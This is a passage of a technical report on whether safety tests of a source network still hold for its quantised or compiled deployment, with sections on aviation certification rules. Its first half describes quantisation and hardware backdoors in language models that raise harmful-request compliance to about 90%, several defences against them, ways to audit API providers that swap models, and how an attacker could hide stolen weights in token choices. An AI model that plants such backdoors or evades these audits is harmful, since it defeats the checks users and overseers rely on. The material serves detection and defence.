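Most of these quantisation backdoors need no trigger, so developers can find them by repeating their safety tests on the quantised model. A rise in compliance from 8% to 93.7% would be easy to detect. This works only if the tests cover the affected behaviour and use the exact format and software that users will get. If the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input, even testing the final program will probably not reveal it.

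Using only a trusted toolchain (the programs that convert and compile the model) prevents attacks like the one mentioned in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), where the attacker manipulates how a compromised quantisation tool rounds. It doesn't prevent the attacks described above, which all worked with unmodified tools. A checksum of the weight file doesn't prevent them either, because the same file produces both the harmless and the harmful behaviour. Knowing who trained the weights is more useful, but this can be difficult with GGUF models because other people often quantise a published model and upload the result.

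Bit-exact replication removes the difference that a compilation or hardware backdoor depends on. The one case where Möller and colleagues' attacks failed shows this. They compared an NVIDIA A100 with another A100 divided into virtual GPUs. One classifier, ResNet, returned identical bits on both, and no attack on it succeeded for that pair. The other two classifiers did not always return identical bits, and the attacks on them worked. Reproducible operators such as those in RepOps could extend this protection to different types of GPU. To guard against a quantisation backdoor, developers would have to treat the quantised network as the source and test it. Exact replication also preserves any backdoor already in the source model.

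Compiler proofs over the real numbers do not detect Chen and colleagues' backdoors, because the compilers' algebra is correct. A proof that includes rounding, which is feasible only for small enough networks, would rightly fail, because the backdoored networks greatly enlarge a tiny rounding difference between two layers. But engineers could not tell from the failure alone whether the network had a backdoor or the ranges were too wide.

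### Removing a backdoor without knowing it

Developers can also change the weights before deployment, for instance by training the model a little further on clean data. A single training step left Möller and colleagues' backdoors with a success rate of at most 6%. In Wang and colleagues' language models, further training cut the average success rate from 85% to 0.6%. It worked less well on Chen and colleagues' two ten-class classifiers, which still sent 24% and 18% of triggered images to the attacker's class, compared with 10% for a clean model. Further training also creates a new source model, so developers have to repeat the tests they rely on.

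Adding random noise to the weights before quantisation can also disrupt a backdoor, but the right amount depends on the model. In the 2025 GGUF study, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B. Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001, and 0.001 made it noticeably less capable.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares several defences on four language models. Its own method runs each layer of the source and quantised models on the same harmless text, finds the directions in which the outputs differ most, and adds a correction that restores the source model's outputs in those directions. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests after an attack called ACL.

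| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 14.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Quantised, no defence | 88.2% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 33.1% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| FlipGuard (changes weights with large rounding errors) | 22.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| QVec (counteracts the shift in the weights) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| QuantGuard (optimises the rounding) | 0.2% | 63.0% | 0% |
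| ReQOR, full correction | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

QVec had a perfect record, but it lowered the models' MMLU scores by 5 to 11 percentage points, while ReQOR raised them slightly. Noise, FlipGuard and QVec also have settings that a defender normally chooses by measuring how often the attack succeeds. A developer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't measure that. ReQOR needs no such measurement, and a smaller version of its correction takes about 3.2% more memory. However, it relies on the source model being harmless, and Seo and colleagues could measure its success only against attacks they already knew.

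### Comparing a service's answers with a trusted copy

Users who reach a model over the internet cannot see which version produced an answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that secretly replace the advertised model with a cheaper one, such as a quantised version. Any safety test of the advertised model was then run on a different model from the one the user receives. A provider can also serve the wrong version by mistake.

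One check is to send the same requests to several providers and compare the results with a reference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites such a comparison for Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2. Some providers' use of software tools was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. A low figure reveals a problem but not its cause, which could be quantisation, a wrong setting or a bug.

Statistical tests are more precise. Model Equality Testing collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy, then measures how closely they match character by character or token by token. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the two models probably differ. Another test uses the trusted copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer against about 100 answers from that copy. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely.

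These tests have to tolerate providers who serve the right model with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed for this, which had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. A dishonest provider could still recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model, so auditors should make their requests look like ordinary use.

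### Recomputing logged answers

An auditor with the weights can check individual tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' method requires a log of the prompt, the answer and the random seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so an auditor who uses the same seed should usually get the same token. The auditor can process the whole answer at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

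Let t be the token in the log and v the token that the auditor's copy prefers. The method calculates

d = (score of v + noise of v) − (score of t + noise of t).

If the tokens match, d is 0, and over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. If they differ, d is the difference between the two totals. Totals of 5.02 and 5.01 give a d of 0.01, which rounding could explain. A d of 3 would suggest a different model, a different seed or a fault. The auditor averages d over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

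This method separated 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly with about 300 tokens. Storing attention data in FP8 is a smaller change and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Providers can also send a compressed record of the network's intermediate values, which reveals 4-bit weights after two tokens. That record does not show that the provider chose the tokens correctly.

Cryptographic proofs would let the auditor avoid rerunning the model, but they are far too slow for normal use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to generate a proof for one token from a model with seven billion weights.

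### The smallest change an auditor can detect

Numerical noise limits these checks in two ways. First, it increases the amount of text needed. If d has a standard deviation of σ and the tokens are roughly independent, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√n. To detect a shift of Δ in the average, n must therefore grow in proportion to

(σ / Δ)².

A provider who substitutes a model on only 10% of requests makes Δ ten times smaller, so the auditor needs 100 times as many tokens.

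Second, more text does not help if the auditor has to accept several honest environments with different averages. Suppose these range from 0.001 to 0.003, and a 4-bit model averages 0.011. An auditor can detect a provider who always uses the 4-bit model. But a provider whose honest average is 0.001 could use it for 10% of tokens and reach only

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.002,

which lies within the honest range however many tokens the auditor checks.

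Karvonen and colleagues ran into this limit with a Qwen3 model. When they accepted results from both A100 and H200 GPUs, the average could not be used to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to tell them apart. Giving more weight to rare, large values of d also helped. They had already excluded another program that ran the same model, because the differences it produced without any tampering were about as large as those from FP8 storage. Auditors therefore have to decide which differences to accept before they can test for a substitution.

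Bit-exact inference would remove both limits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that with batch-invariant kernels and identical hardware and software, an auditor could check for equality. A single mismatch would prove that something had changed. If 1% of answers came from another model and each contained a detectable difference, checking 300 random answers would find at least one of them with about 95% probability. A similar model may choose the same tokens in a short answer, so comparing the scores as well would make the check more sensitive. Processing a whole answer at once is faster, but for the equality check to work that way, the kernels would also have to return the same bits as when the model writes one token at a time.

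An attacker who has taken over a server could use the remaining noise to hide stolen data, such as the model's weights, in the choice between nearly tied tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes recomputing answers on a separate, trusted server. For a Qwen3 model, this cut the information an attacker could hide to below 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. With bit-exact inference and a fixed seed, only one token would be valid at each step, so an attacker could not hide data in the choice of tokens.

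## What a safety argument may claim from each kind of evidence

A safety argument consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. In the 2026 helicopter project, the claim might be that the weight estimator's average error in service will stay below 3.15% of the maximum takeoff weight. The evidence is an average error of 1.9% on 2,110 recorded samples. For this evidence to support the claim, the samples have to resemble the takeoffs the helicopter will make, and the program on the flight computer has to behave like the one that was tested.

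Aviation engineers can't assume that the second condition holds. They normally have to verify avionics software on the target hardware, unless they can justify why results from another environment still apply (Valot et al., 2025). Anyone who wants to reuse tests of the source model therefore has to justify doing so.

### Three routes to the deployed model

Valot and colleagues describe three ways to meet this burden. Engineers can repeat the whole verification on the deployed model, replicate the source model exactly, or show that the deployed model's differences from the source model stay within an error budget.

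Engineers who repeat the verification can claim that the deployed model itself passed the tests. They need no assumption about the source model, but they must test the same program, hardware and settings that will be used in service. The tests may take little computing time. At the helicopter project's limit of one millisecond per estimate, 2,110 samples take about two seconds, and 3.8 million take about an hour. But engineers need the true values as well as the inputs, and they have to repeat the tests whenever the compiler or processor changes. If the deployed model has lost a property, they find out late and have to correct the implementation. They can't repeat a mathematical proof by running the program, so they need a new proof that covers the deployed arithmetic.

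Exact replication supports the much broader claim that every result that depends only on the source model's outputs carries over, including results of tests nobody has thought of yet. The match has to hold for all inputs, and engineers need a full record of the source environment. Valot and colleagues call reproducing a training framework's code "highly costly".

The 2026 project took less effort because Valot and colleagues could redesign the network and generate its C code. They also kept the weights in a separate data file, so they can retrain the network without changing the code or its certification records. If the outputs match bit for bit because the code fixes the order of operations, they should still match after retraining. For the integer version, engineers would have to check that the new weights cannot cause an overflow.

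With an error budget, engineers can claim only that the deployed model still meets the listed thresholds. This claim holds only if the source model beat each threshold by a margin, the deployed model's outputs stay within the tolerance, and the formula linking the margin to the tolerance is correct. The published formula for squared errors was incorrect. Much of the extra work falls to the data scientists, who have to train a network that performs better than required. If the source model only just meets a threshold on its maximum error, the tolerance is zero and the implementers must replicate the model exactly. The benefit of an error budget is that the two teams can work separately, and only the data scientists need the true values.

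Repeating the tests on the served version is usually the practical choice for a language model in a data centre, because no existing tool can prove a useful tolerance for a network with billions of weights.

### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The table applies only if the evidence is sound. Its last column lists what would defeat each claim, and engineers can turn each entry into a condition to check.

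| Evidence | Strongest claim about the deployed model | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replication, with a reason why it holds for every input | It has every input-output property of the source model, including proved ones if the proof covered the source's rounding | A different compiler option, library, batch size or chip; an incomplete record of the source environment |
| Identical bits on n independent samples, with no further reason | With 95% confidence, it differs from the source on at most about 3/n of similar inputs | Related samples; new operating conditions; an attacker who chooses the input |
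| Proved tolerance e over a region | Within that region, it respects every output limit that the source meets by at least e, and makes every decision that the source makes with a lead above 2e | An input outside the region; a proof that ignored rounding; too small a margin |
| Tolerance e met on n independent samples | With 95% confidence, its outputs are within e of the source's on all but about 3/n of similar inputs | The same as for identical bits on samples; also a rare but very large error, if the requirement limits the maximum |
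| Test scores of the deployed model alone | Its average performance on similar inputs is close to the measured score | A requirement about particular inputs or rare failures |
| Test scores of the source model alone | None | Any conversion whose effect nobody has checked |

A claim of equivalence should state which property holds, for which inputs, in which environment and with what confidence, because the word *equivalent* alone is too vague. For the helicopter load estimator, engineers could write, "With 95% confidence, the C code on the T1042 processor returns a value within 0.003 of the Keras network's for at least 99.85% of inputs like those sampled." The 2,000 test samples support this claim if they are independent, but they don't show that the same tolerance holds for every input.

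*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. The exception is a space small enough to test completely, such as the 8-bit input grid of an ACAS Xu network.

### EASA's objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects from applicants in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA calls the source model the "trained model" and the deployed model the "inference model". The table summarises the objectives that affect the relationship between them.

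| Objective | What the applicant should do | How EASA expects applicants to do it |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01 | Assess the safety of the system | Use metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs |
| IMP-01 | Write requirements for the implementation | Include tolerances for comparing the two models' outputs |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, and validate its effect on behaviour and performance | Describe the tools and hardware for each step and confirm that it has no impact, allowing for the tolerances |
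| IMP-05 | Develop the software and hardware under a suitable assurance process | Follow existing aviation standards, although GPUs will need new guidance |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the model's defined properties | List the properties first, then use specific methods such as formal proof |
| IMP-07 | Assess the effect of differences between the training platform and the one used for verification | Analyse differences such as mathematical libraries |
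| IMP-08 | Measure the inference model's performance on the test set | Explain any difference from the trained model's scores and pass the result to the safety assessment |

EASA does not require bit-for-bit identity, since IMP-01 explicitly allows tolerances. IMP-07 does not apply if engineers repeat the verification of all the model's properties on the target platform.

If an optimisation affects behaviour or performance, the applicant has to take it back to the learning process and verify the changed model there, so the optimised network in effect becomes the new source model. EASA's examples of allowable optimisations are the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed point, and Winograd's method for convolutions. Both may need extra care, because coarse fixed-point arithmetic can change decisions, and Winograd's method led to more false robustness proofs than any other method that Jia and Rinard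 tested. An applicant who relies on robustness proofs needs a tolerance that protects both the proofs and the accuracy score.

Even with an exact replica, the applicant must still meet IMP-08. IMP-09 and IMP-10 also call for checks of the inference model's stability under disturbances such as sensor noise and its robustness in adverse conditions, and IMP-11 adds tests on the target platform. In 2025, Valot and colleagues interpreted semantics preservation to mean that engineers do not have to repeat the design-phase verification on the deployed model. Issue 02 appears to give applicants less scope to omit that work.

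They also criticise IMP-08 for limiting verification to the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. A direct comparison of the two programs could use many more inputs.

The safety assessment under SA-01 raises a different problem, because a typical test score is an average and a safety assessment needs the probability of a failure. EASA acknowledges this. Suppose the failure is a weight estimate that is wrong by at least 10% of the maximum takeoff weight. An average error of 1.9% guarantees only that such failures make up no more than 1.9 / 10 = 19% of estimates. The true share is probably far lower, but engineers have to count the failures to find out. If deployment changes each estimate by at most e, they can do this on the source model with a stricter limit:

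share of deployed errors of 10% or more ≤ share of source errors of (10% − e) or more.

EASA also limits how critical the network can be. Aviation engineers assign each piece of software or hardware a design assurance level, from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will accept machine learning only if none of the software or hardware that implements it is at level A or B. The helicopter weight estimator is at level C.

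### From guidance to binding rules

EASA can make the concept paper's objectives binding on a particular applicant, even though the paper is not law. Its special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which supplements the rules for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in Issue 01, the paper's previous version.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's official plan for this work, *Artificial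 intelligence trustworthiness*, bases it on Issue 02, so the objectives in the table may well influence the binding rules.

A proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, as EASA (2026) reported to a conference of aviation authorities. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August.

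Applicants still have to choose their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools to use for objectives such as those covering the system's operating conditions.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

A joint committee of two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019. Its main standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator in August 2025, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A volume of supporting information is due in June 2027.

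The first issue covers only supervised learning that takes place before deployment, and nothing above level C, which matches EASA's limit for aircraft. Air traffic control software has its own scales, and there the 2025 draft goes one step further than Issue 02 by including software assurance level 2, which EASA excludes for now.

In the standard, a model description connects the training process to the existing rules for software and hardware. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot check one component at a time whether the implementation matches the trained model. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of a network that runs partly on an ordinary processor, under the software standard, and partly on a programmable chip, under the hardware standard. Both parts could meet their own requirements while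 the complete network returns different results from the source model, for instance because one part passes its numbers on in the wrong format.

### The FAA's position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it prefers to use existing certification processes and settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. Their example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The function is only at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how to show compliance.

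The FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 focuses on the development process and not enough on the deployed product. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

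This account comes from industry. Fabre works for Airbus Helicopters and co-wrote both helicopter papers, and Cofer works for Collins. If the account is accurate, the FAA will give little weight to evidence about the source model alone. A company that wants approval from both the FAA and EASA may therefore do best to repeat the full verification on the target hardware, which would give the FAA evidence about the deployed system and make EASA's IMP-07 unnecessary.

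The FAA's preference for existing processes may not last. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, which monitors a system while it operates and could limit the harm from a difference that engineers missed before deployment.

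### Is exact replication a reasonable demand?

Gauffriau and colleagues read the draft standard as a demand for exact replication and gave their reasons in 2023. They consider deployment software that hides its internal calculations or makes small changes to the model acceptable for ordinary products but not for highly safety-critical ones. They want engineers to preserve the network's meaning at every step, from the training framework to the description, the code and the final program.

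Requiring an exact match also means that nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable, and any mismatch shows that something has changed. With a tolerance, a real fault can pass as rounding error, as six of the kernel bugs found with RACER did.

The main objection to requiring exact replication is that the source model's exact bits have no special value. They include the rounding errors of one framework on one machine, and a more accurate program would fail the comparison. In the 2025 experiments, the C code on the flight processor did not match the source exactly but stayed far within even the corrected tolerances, so rejecting it would not have made the helicopter safer. Requiring an exact match can also rule out fast instructions and chip makers' libraries. Gauffriau and colleagues could not achieve one themselves on an NVIDIA board.

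The same five people proposed error budgets in 2025 to avoid exact replication, then required exact replication in 2026. One of them, Claire Pagetti, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. In the 2025 helicopter project, the team tried to reproduce existing Keras networks, but in the 2026 one they could adapt the network and choose the compiler options. Exact replication is therefore a reasonable demand when engineers control the network's design, the code and the compiler. It is much harder to justify for a network that someone else trained and that must run on a GPU with undocumented kernels.

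EASA's tolerances allow a compromise. Engineers could accept a small difference between the outputs of the training framework and the generated C code, but require the C code to produce bit-identical outputs on a desktop computer and on the flight processor. They would then need to bound only the difference between the framework and the C code, and could run any later test on the desktop version.
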